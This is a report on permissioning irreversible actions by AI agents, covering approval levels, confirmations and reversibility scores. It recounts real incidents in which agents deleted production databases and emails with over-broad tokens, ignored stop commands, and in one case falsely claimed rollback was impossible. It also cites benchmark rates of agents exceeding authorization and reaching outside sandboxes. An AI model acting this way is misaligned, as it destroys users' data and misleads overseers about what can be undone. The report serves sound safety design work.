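# Permissioning irreversible real-world actions for autonomous software agents

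## Which actions need permission, and three ways to restrict them

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Most agents work on files and code, where a mistake takes a few minutes to fix. Some can also access physical controls or records with no backup, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. Permissioning means deciding what such an agent may do alone, what needs someone's approval, and what it must be unable to do.

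In this report, an action counts as irreversible when nobody can undo its harmful effects in time by means known to work. Suppose an agent on a hospital ward at night can silence patient monitors, unlock doors and change the rate at which infusion pumps feed drugs into a vein. Turning the sound back on, locking the door or restoring the old rate does not undo the harm if a patient stopped breathing during the silence, a confused patient walked out, or the pump ran for ten minutes at five times the dose. The same command can be reversible in some circumstances and irreversible in others. For example, silencing an alarm for thirty seconds with a nurse at the bedside is less likely to cause irreversible harm than silencing it until morning.

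Some published designs for hospital wards and buildings let an agent do only two things on its own, which are to read data and propose actions. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and the devices in operating rooms and intensive care units. The agent can read device states and alarms and submit a proposed action for a dry run, but it has no authority to operate anything. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, sets a similar limit for closed-loop control, where the language model advises and conventional control software decides. These restrictions are defensible, though they give up much of what an agent is for. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with more authority, in testing at Lawrence Berkeley National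 Laboratory, that moves the real motors of an X-ray beamline at a scientist's request.

### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to a program or device, such as "set pump 12 to 8 millilitres an hour". Software around the model, called the harness, runs the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. This repeats until the task is done or the agent stops to ask something. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment (the files and systems within reach), and treats each as a possible point of oversight.

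A tool call takes effect only because credentials go with it, usually a token, which is a piece of data that proves to the receiving service whose authority the request carries. If the pump's server receives only a valid token from the charge nurse's account, nothing in the request shows that a model wrote it. In Lightfall, the agent uses the token of whoever has logged in, so it can set device positions and abort scans with a staff token but not with an ordinary user's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. On the ward, the service passes the command to the pump, and the pump's own controller then turns the motor.

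### Where a check can sit

A check on the pump change can sit at four points along that route.

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write a rule into its prompt, for example that it must never change an infusion rate without asking the nurse. Such a rule takes a minute to write and can cover situations that nobody thought to list.

The next place to restrict actions is the harness, which can compare every tool call with a list before running it. *OptAgent* (2026), a system of agents for building operations, gives each agent a card that names the tools it may call. In Anthropic's apps, the user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can be allowed to read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation.

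The service that receives the call can also refuse it. Home Assistant, a program for running smart homes, has an interface for language models that reaches only the devices exposed to it and excludes administrative tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) found that interface too narrow and connected its agent through the program's general interface instead, though it kept critical devices out of the test. This kind of check covers only one interface, so an agent with credentials for another can bypass it.

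The third way to restrict actions is in the device itself. A pump can have a built-in maximum rate, and a machine can have an interlock, which blocks an action or forces a safe state when some physical condition is not met. At the Berkeley beamline, the device controllers enforce limits on motion, and separate hardware safety systems govern radiation and access to the enclosures. Both block unsafe commands whether a person or a model sent them. Pandolfi and colleagues say that the token checks and confirmation prompts at higher levels reduce mistakes and leave a record, but are not the primary safety mechanism.

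A ward needs checks in the harness as well as on the device, because a check has less context the closer it is to the hardware. A built-in maximum of 100 millilitres an hour will stop a request for 500, but it won't stop a request for 80 that is wrong for this patient. The harness has the conversation, the order and perhaps the patient's record, and can at least compare them.

### Why an instruction is a request

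Unlike the other checks, the instruction in the prompt only makes some behaviour more likely. The model receives it as text, along with everything else the agent reads, and nothing between the tool call and the pump tests whether the agent complied. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that prompts and training shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it is able to do.

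*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly agents tend to exceed what their users authorized. Its 286 test tasks are based on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user asked for. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of unauthorized actions. In one example, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some. The test environment deliberately made the unauthorized actions technically possible, because being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it, but it also provided an authorized way to finish each task. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs.

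Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model and harness and 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents also overstepped without an attacker. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the material (17.6%).

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures, so the 19.2% is not a forecast for everyday work. Most of the instructions also left the agent to infer the boundary, and an explicit prohibition may well work better. But explicit rules fail too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents involving deployed agents, including some in which agents did not follow rules set before they ran and some that ended only when somebody intervened from outside the conversation. Writing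 the instruction is still sensible as a way to lower the odds of a bad call, but permission has to come from something that can block the call.

### Three approaches, three questions

Designers restrict agents in three main ways. People sometimes discuss these as alternatives, but they answer different questions.

Authorization levels determine *who or what must approve* an action before it runs, based on classes that a designer defines beforehand. Anthropic's three settings are a very simple version. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes a clinical version in which agents at one level may prepare and queue orders, referrals and messages, but a clinician must review each one independently before it takes effect. On the ward, reading a monitor might need no approval, unlocking an internal door might need approval from the nurse in charge, and permanently disabling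 an alarm might be something no one can approve through the agent. People can set these levels when nobody is in a hurry, but the levels don't ensure that the nurse reads a request before approving it.

Confirmations determine how approval is given. Each one asks a person or an automated reviewer to approve one proposed action or plan. Lightfall asks the operator a yes/no question before any motor move beyond a set distance. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start, because users sometimes stop paying attention to a long series of individual prompts. The timing of a request matters as much as its wording. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent asks after it has already committed an irreversible action, the request only notifies the reviewer and gives them no control.

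Any such check can let a harmful action through (a missed danger) or stop a proper one (a false block). *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, gives a rough comparison of the two for agents that decide for themselves when to ask. In 4.2% of the reports, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked needlessly. The real gap may be smaller, because people probably complain more readily about a lost file than about an extra question.

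Reversibility scores determine which actions need approval. A score is a number or class giving the likelihood that someone can undo an action's effects before harm follows. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the designer's choice to require approval from the action's reversibility, which depends on what the tool does and what rolling the action back would take in practice. For example, a consultant's approval of a dose does not make the dose easier to withdraw. A score cannot stop an action unless another part of the system acts on it.

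The pump change needs all three. It is held because of its score, its level determines which clinician must agree, and the confirmation shows that clinician the patient, the drug, the old rate and the new one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines the approaches in a similar way. Because people cannot approve every step of a long task, it recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It would also let developers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This needs care with irreversible actions, because a good record makes an error less likely but doesn't make it repairable. If the record comes mostly from reversible actions, it is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle irreversible ones.

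### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most direct count. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. Its own model, Claude, classified each call from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval.

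When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude's reports of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. The figure for apparent human involvement is therefore an upper bound on what the context showed, although some customers may have people reviewing the work further downstream, where Anthropic cannot see them. Claude also could not distinguish live use from tests. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

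A more serious limit here is that Claude judged each call separately. Silencing an alarm for two minutes may look harmless, and so may a small change in rate. But an agent that does both in sequence has changed a patient's treatment while removing the warning that something is wrong. Anthropic could not reconstruct such sequences from its API data.

The 0.8% figure also does not apply to a ward. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a command can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that controls alarms, locks and pumps would have a far higher share of irreversible calls. The sample included some physical work. One group of calls concerned moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, with an average risk score of 4.8 out of 10, and another concerned responding to fires. Anthropic cannot tell how much of this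 was simulated.

Other evidence suggests that agents are gaining more power to act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads show what developers install, not what agents do. The increase is also compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, which people can generally reverse.

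A small share of calls can account for most of the risk. In every 1,000 calls, 8 are irreversible and 992 are not. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong on any call, and an irreversible mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The irreversible calls then account for 8,000 units of expected harm and the others for 992, so 0.8% of the calls account for 89% of the risk. The factor of 1,000 is invented, but the irreversible calls account for more than half the risk whenever a mistake on one of them does over 124 times as much harm (992 divided by 8). Giving a patient the wrong dose is easily more than 124 times as harmful as misnaming a file.

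Zhang and colleagues found little sign that agents make fewer errors when the stakes are high. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to ask a person to approve everything, since at Anthropic's rate the reviewer would see 124 reversible calls for each irreversible one. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, and points to experienced users of Claude Code, who approve less beforehand and interrupt more. But Anthropic sells agents, and those users were mostly writing software, which they can test and revert. Interrupting an agent can't undo a dose that the pump has already delivered, so irreversible calls have to be checked before they run.

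## What agents have done when they could act irreversibly

Agents have deleted live company databases and part of a working inbox without approval. In the best-documented cases, permissioning failed in different ways. One agent found a credential that allowed far more than its task required. Another lost its instruction to wait. Others acted on the wrong system, and in one of those cases the backups were also lost. The faults overlap, so each case appears below under the one that seems to have mattered most.

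### Credentials wider than the task

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a programming agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

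The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token to authorize the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single delete request, and nine seconds later the production database that customers depended on was gone. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost too.

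PocketOS restored its service from the newest backup Crane could find, which was three months old. The next morning, customers turned up to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's version for Railway, agrees with Crane's on the command and where the agent found the token, but not on what kind of token Crane could have made. Crane says nobody could limit a Railway token at all. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

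Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, but not what it can do there. (A separate login scheme for third-party apps does have finer permissions.) A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented this deletion. But the job Crane had in mind called for a token that could only edit domains, and the list has none.

The data was recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that both Crane and Railway were saying so by 30 April. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions requested through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour period to the programming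 interface. Part of the harm was still irreversible in the sense used here, because the records were restored too late for Saturday's customers.

Agents often hold more authority than they need. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) attributes this to organizations granting permissions by role, which changes slowly, while assigning work by task, which can change every hour. An automated build system's account may be able to cancel any job in the project even when its task concerns only one pipeline. A hospital would have the same problem if it gave an agent a charge nurse's token, which covers every pump on the ward, to adjust pump 12.

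Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes it afterwards, based on the conversation, and is likely to apologize when questioned angrily, whatever caused the error. The request that deleted the volume and the token's permissions are much better evidence, and they are enough to explain how the deletion was possible.

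The rule that the agent quoted in its confession forbade destructive commands in git, the program that keeps versions of code. The agent deleted the data through Railway's interface instead, a method the rule's author had not anticipated.

### A rule lost from working memory

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an agent running on a home computer, to manage email. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about what happened in February 2026. Yue had told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026), before Yue connected the agent to the real one.

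A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation outgrows that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent then began deleting emails. Yue's explanation is that the summary left out the instruction to wait.

Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

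Compaction can explain why the agent started, but it does not explain well why the agent kept going, since the later messages were new. The harness may not have passed them to the model until a running batch of commands had finished. Yue was not sure of the full cause either. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue describes having already removed every "be proactive" instruction found in the agent's files and still not knowing whether one remained. Crane mentions a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a bug in the mode that was supposed to restrain the agent.

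It is uncertain how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly reports about 200, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. Mail services usually keep deleted messages for a few weeks, and much of the loss may therefore have been reversible.

The same failure could be more dangerous on the ward, where a night of monitor readings could push the instruction "ask before changing a rate" out of the conversation, just as Yue's mail pushed out an earlier instruction. The problem did not appear during the weeks on the test inbox because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Anyone testing an agent therefore needs to give it as much data as it will meet in use. They also need to be able to stop it by shutting down the process or revoking its access token, since a typed "stop" is only more text for the model to read.

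### The wrong target, and backups that went with it

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes, according to Tom's Hardware. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that an agent working in development had deleted data from production. Lemkin's instruction was the only safeguard keeping the agent in development from changing production data.

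The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's own introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. An agent's claim about whether an action can be undone is therefore no better evidence than its apology. The false claim did Lemkin little harm in the end, though someone less persistent might have given up on data that was still there. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly classifies an action as reversible has no reason to stop and ask. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's fixes included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

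In 2026, an agent acted on the wrong target while its user was watching. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Fortune (2026) covered the incident, and Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes it in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Both sites shared one installation of Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Claude had advised keeping them separate, but Grigorev wanted to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Terraform records what it has built in a "state file", and on the night of 26 February that file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the job, and asked the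 agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was doing that, Grigorev copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it over the current one, so the state file Terraform was using now listed the entire course platform. The agent then said it would finish the cleanup with "terraform destroy", which removes what the state file lists, because this would be simpler than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and did not object. The command removed the network, the servers, a database holding two and a half years of coursework, and the database's automatic snapshots.

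Grigorev could have refused the command but let it run, because it would have been right for the state file that Grigorev believed was loaded. A different file was loaded, so the command carried out a different deletion from the one Grigorev had accepted. A confirmation prompt showing only the words "terraform destroy" would not have helped, but a list of what the command was about to remove might have.

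Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev now runs every Terraform command manually and keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. An automated job also restores the latest backup to a fresh database each night and tests it with a query. This nightly test is worth copying because Grigorev had never fully tested a restore before needing one.

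PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered the data their agents had deleted because, in each case, the hosting company still had a copy. Neither owner had known that it would. A hospital or a building can't count on anything similar, since a patient given an overdose, for example, can't be restored from a backup.

### How often agents overstep

Cases from the news can't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody counts the times an agent left a database intact, and founders who lost data have more reason to post about it than founders whose agents asked first. Nearly all the cases also involve software. Even the closest parallels to silencing a physical alarm, in which agents cancelled alerts or weakened monitoring, happened on computer systems. The cases show what can happen to an agent's permissions, but a hospital can't use them to estimate its own agent's failure rate.

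Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The report is unusual in stating how many transcripts were searched. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought internet access was possible. After the fourth turned up elsewhere, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

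Three incidents in 141,000 is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The rates differ so much because the larger pool covers a far wider range of material, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An incident count is informative only when compared with the number of runs in which the agent could have caused an incident.

Controlled tests avoid this problem because the researchers give every agent the opportunity. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, used a language model to simulate high-stakes tools so that mistakes did no real damage. The much more recent study by Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, directly measures how often agents overstep their authority, and is the source of the 19.2% rate given earlier.

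Zhang and colleagues define an agent's authority by the user's instruction. An agent oversteps if it takes any action on the task's list of unauthorized actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks for the cause of a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent returns the correct fix, but it oversteps by first posting a reply on the forum that contains sensitive code.

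The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including finance, travel, software and healthcare (26 tasks). The agents worked with simulated services, and each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns. An AI judge marked the results and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 verdicts about overstepping. The judge looked only for the listed actions, so it may have missed other kinds of overstepping.

| Model | Overstepped, low reasoning effort | Overstepped, high reasoning effort | Asked the user before finishing | Completed the task |
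|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% | 94.8% |

With both effort settings combined, overstepping rates ranged from 15.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.7% for GLM 5.3. The harness made little difference on average (18.1% to 19.7%), although GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped noticeably more often in Anthropic's harness than in the other two. Average rates were also nearly equal at low and high reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more.

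Across all 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate at which agents completed tasks was uncorrelated with the rate at which they overstepped their bounds. GLM 5.3, for example, finished nearly as many tasks as the best model but overstepped the most. A hospital therefore can't tell how likely an agent is to overstep from how much work it completes.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the rest. The association held after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it may not be causal. Unlike real users, the simulated user was also always available and refused every proposal on the forbidden list. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked only after it had first overstepped.

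Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. If each run had the same independent 19% risk, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one overstep, but only 24.3% did. Overstepping therefore seems to be concentrated in particular pairings of agent and task, so a few trials of an agent on the exact job it will do should be more informative than its average score.

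### How much the model matters

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In a test with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

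*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the test included 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts stressed urgency, but none told the model to leave the sandbox or permitted it to use what was outside.

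Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used something from outside without reasonable grounds for thinking it was allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models still look outside fairly often but mostly don't use what they find, which at PocketOS would have meant coming across the token without using it.

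Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. It designed the scenarios to be tempting and turned off its products' usual safeguards, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. They do show that a test result for one model may not hold for another, even from the same company. A hospital that has tested its agent on one model would have to test it again before switching.

When the prompt described the sandbox, said what was off limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or below. Nothing enforces these instructions, though. A rate of 2% across 1,700 scenarios is still 34 cases, and an instruction can drop out of a long conversation, as Yue's apparently did. Anthropic then combined the instructions with a tool for reporting gaps and an automated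 check on each command before it ran. Unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Even so, Anthropic says developers still have to configure the sandbox properly and repair its holes, which for PocketOS would have meant taking the token off the disk.

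## Scoring how reversible an action is

The owners of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club found out whether they could undo a deletion only after an agent had made one. Anyone who sets an agent's permissions has to estimate beforehand how reversible each action available to the agent is.

### Four meanings of "reversible"

People who call an action reversible may mean that the setting can be restored, that the consequences can be undone, that there is time to undo them before harm follows, or that someone will notice in time to try. A nurse can stop an infusion pump in a second, but that doesn't remove the drug already given. Some drugs have an antidote, but it has to reach the patient early enough, and nobody will fetch it until someone sees that the rate is wrong. Permission to act should depend on all four conditions, not just on whether the setting can be restored.

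*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exactly reversing a digital action: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). After an R1 call, someone can restore the previous state exactly. A further action, such as a refund, can make good an R2 call at a known and limited cost. Recovering from an R3 call takes a human, an outside process or an open-ended amount of effort. R3 includes changes to access and to physical equipment. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, 31 are R1 and 115 are R4. These classifications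 are drafts made with AI help, so the proportions are rough.

A better model doesn't help much once the action has run. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar set of classes to show that when an action has no exact inverse, no planner, prompt or model can avoid the burden of compensating for it. An action can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the value it changed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gives the example of a change made without the committee approval it needed. Resetting the field is easy, but it doesn't supply the missing approval.

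### A working score

The four meanings reduce to two estimates. As an illustration, not a validated measure:

R = 1 − (chance of noticing in time × chance that restoring works)

R is the chance that a mistaken action does harm that nobody undoes in time, so a higher R means a less reversible action. "Restoring" means undoing the consequences as well as changing the setting back. All the inputs in this table are invented.

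| Action | Noticed in time | Restoring works | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence an alarm for five minutes, nurse nearby | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.118 |
| Delete a database, backup tested | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.145 |
| Unlock a ward door | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.406 |
| Delete a database, backup never tested | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Disable an alarm permanently | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.706 |

The two alarm actions are equally easy to reverse as settings, but their scores differ widely because the five-minute silence ends by itself, while a disabled alarm gives no sign that anything is wrong until the patient is in trouble. The better fix is therefore an automatic expiry. If it raised the chance of noticing to 0.90, the score of the permanent disable would fall from 0.706 to 0.118, whereas perfect restoration would lower it only to 0.700.

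The figures for the two backups come from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). Eight successful test restores out of eight give 9/10. No tests at all give 1/2, which reflects the lack of evidence. Thirty successful nightly restores like the ones Grigorev now runs would give about 0.97. The rule assumes that the test resembles the real emergency, and often it doesn't. The backups at PocketOS were in the volume that the agent deleted, so a test restore the day before would have succeeded without showing whether the backups would survive the deletion. The second estimate therefore has to be the chance that restoring works *after this particular action*.

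R doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. The five-minute silence and the database deletion score almost the same, but a mistaken silence can kill a patient, while a mistaken deletion may lose a day's bookings. To compare them, a hospital would have to multiply R by the chance that the action is wrong and by the size of the harm. It would also be sensible to ignore the third decimal place of R. Broad classes like those of Waghmare and Sufi lose some detail but are easier to defend.

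### Why an irreversible loss counts for more

In a 1974 paper on developing natural land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice is worse than its expected harm suggests if better information is on the way. Suppose an agent could delete some old records. Deleting them today saves $1,100 in storage, and deleting them in a month saves $1,000. There is a 20% chance that an audit announced during the month will need them, and losing them would then cost $5,000. Deleting today is worth $1,100 − (20% × $5,000) = $100 on average. Waiting is worth 80% × $1,000 = $800 on average, because the agent can keep the records if there is an audit and delete them if there isn't. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value.

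This result depends on learning something during the wait. If nobody would hear about the audit until after the month was up, waiting would gain nothing and deleting today would be better. Making an agent wait is worthwhile when someone will review the matter in the meantime.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind turned a related idea into a training penalty for agents called relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, they compare how easily the agent could reach it after an action with how easily it could have reached it after doing nothing. Reachability falls with distance, so with a discount of 0.9 per step, a state one step away scores 0.9 and a state five steps away scores 0.59. An action that moves a state from one step away to five reduces its reachability by 0.31, and an action that makes it unreachable reduces it by the full 0.9. The penalty is the average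 reduction over all states, with increases counted as zero. It needs no list of forbidden actions, but its basic form weights every state equally, so it penalizes losing access to a trivial state as much as losing access to a vital one.

An agent can also learn reversibility from experience. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to guess which of two observations came first. The change between them is probably irreversible if one nearly always follows the other, as broken glass follows an intact vase, and probably reversible if either order is about equally likely. The method needs no human labels, but it can miss effects that aren't recorded. The ward's pump logs contain rates going up and down all night, so a network trained on them would wrongly classify rate changes as reversible, because the logs don't include the drug already in the patient's blood.

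### Combining irreversibility with other risks

A tool call can be perfectly reversible and still be dangerous, for example because it exposes private records. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, propose scoring each action on three scales and keeping the worst:

R_P = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Confidentiality measures how sensitive the data is, and scope measures how far the effects spread. Shi and colleagues then score trust in the agent's information and plan at no more than 1 and divide that score by R_P. The agent acts alone only if the result is high enough, and their worked example uses a threshold of 1.2.

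An agent with a trust of 0.9 might try to delete the only copy of one patient's monitor readings, an action scored 0.1 for confidentiality, 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 for scope. The average of the three scores is 0.4, and 0.9 ÷ 0.4 is 2.25, so the deletion would run unsupervised. Dividing by the maximum score instead gives 0.9, and the deletion would not run unsupervised. No action scored 1.0 on any scale could pass under the maximum, since trust can't exceed 1. An average lets two low scores offset a high one, and each further scale added to the form dilutes the high score more. The maximum has drawbacks too, because one inflated score is enough to hold up a proper action, and an action that scores 0.6 on all three scales is treated the same as one that scores 0.6 on a single scale and lower on the others.

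*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same worst-case principle to a sequence of steps. A person writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Software then looks for a chain of undo steps, scores each step between 0 and 1, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. It vetoes any sequence that scores under 0.80. This rule catches a single irreversible step but can overstate how reversible a long sequence is. If the scores were independent probabilities, ten steps at 0.9 would have only a 35% chance of all being undone, but the sequence would still score 0.9.

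Kang and colleagues tested this veto on six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the shop it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. For one model on the airline tasks, a version that refused nearly every change gained about as much as the full system (0.087 against 0.080), so it isn't clear that the reasoning about undo steps caused the gain. A reversibility score is better used to decide who must approve an action than to forbid it, because people often want irreversible actions taken.

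### What a tool's own label is worth

The easiest place to find a score is the tool itself. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a tool's maker attach yes/no labels to the tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own account of these labels, describes four: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. An agent's software might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. If a label is missing, the software is supposed to assume the riskier answer.

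"Destructive" here means that a tool may overwrite or remove something rather than just add to it. Sending an email only adds something, so a developer can honestly label an email tool non-destructive, even though an email can't be recalled once someone has read it. The label also covers the whole tool, while the effect depends on what the agent asks it to do. Waghmare and Sufi point out that even a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can call a function that changes data.

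The larger problem is that whoever runs the tool writes the label, and nothing checks it. A malicious server can offer a "read-only" tool that deletes files. The Model Context Protocol therefore calls every label a hint, and its reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns programmers never to base decisions about a tool on labels from an untrusted server. A label from the hospital's own engineers is more useful, but it still can't block an action.

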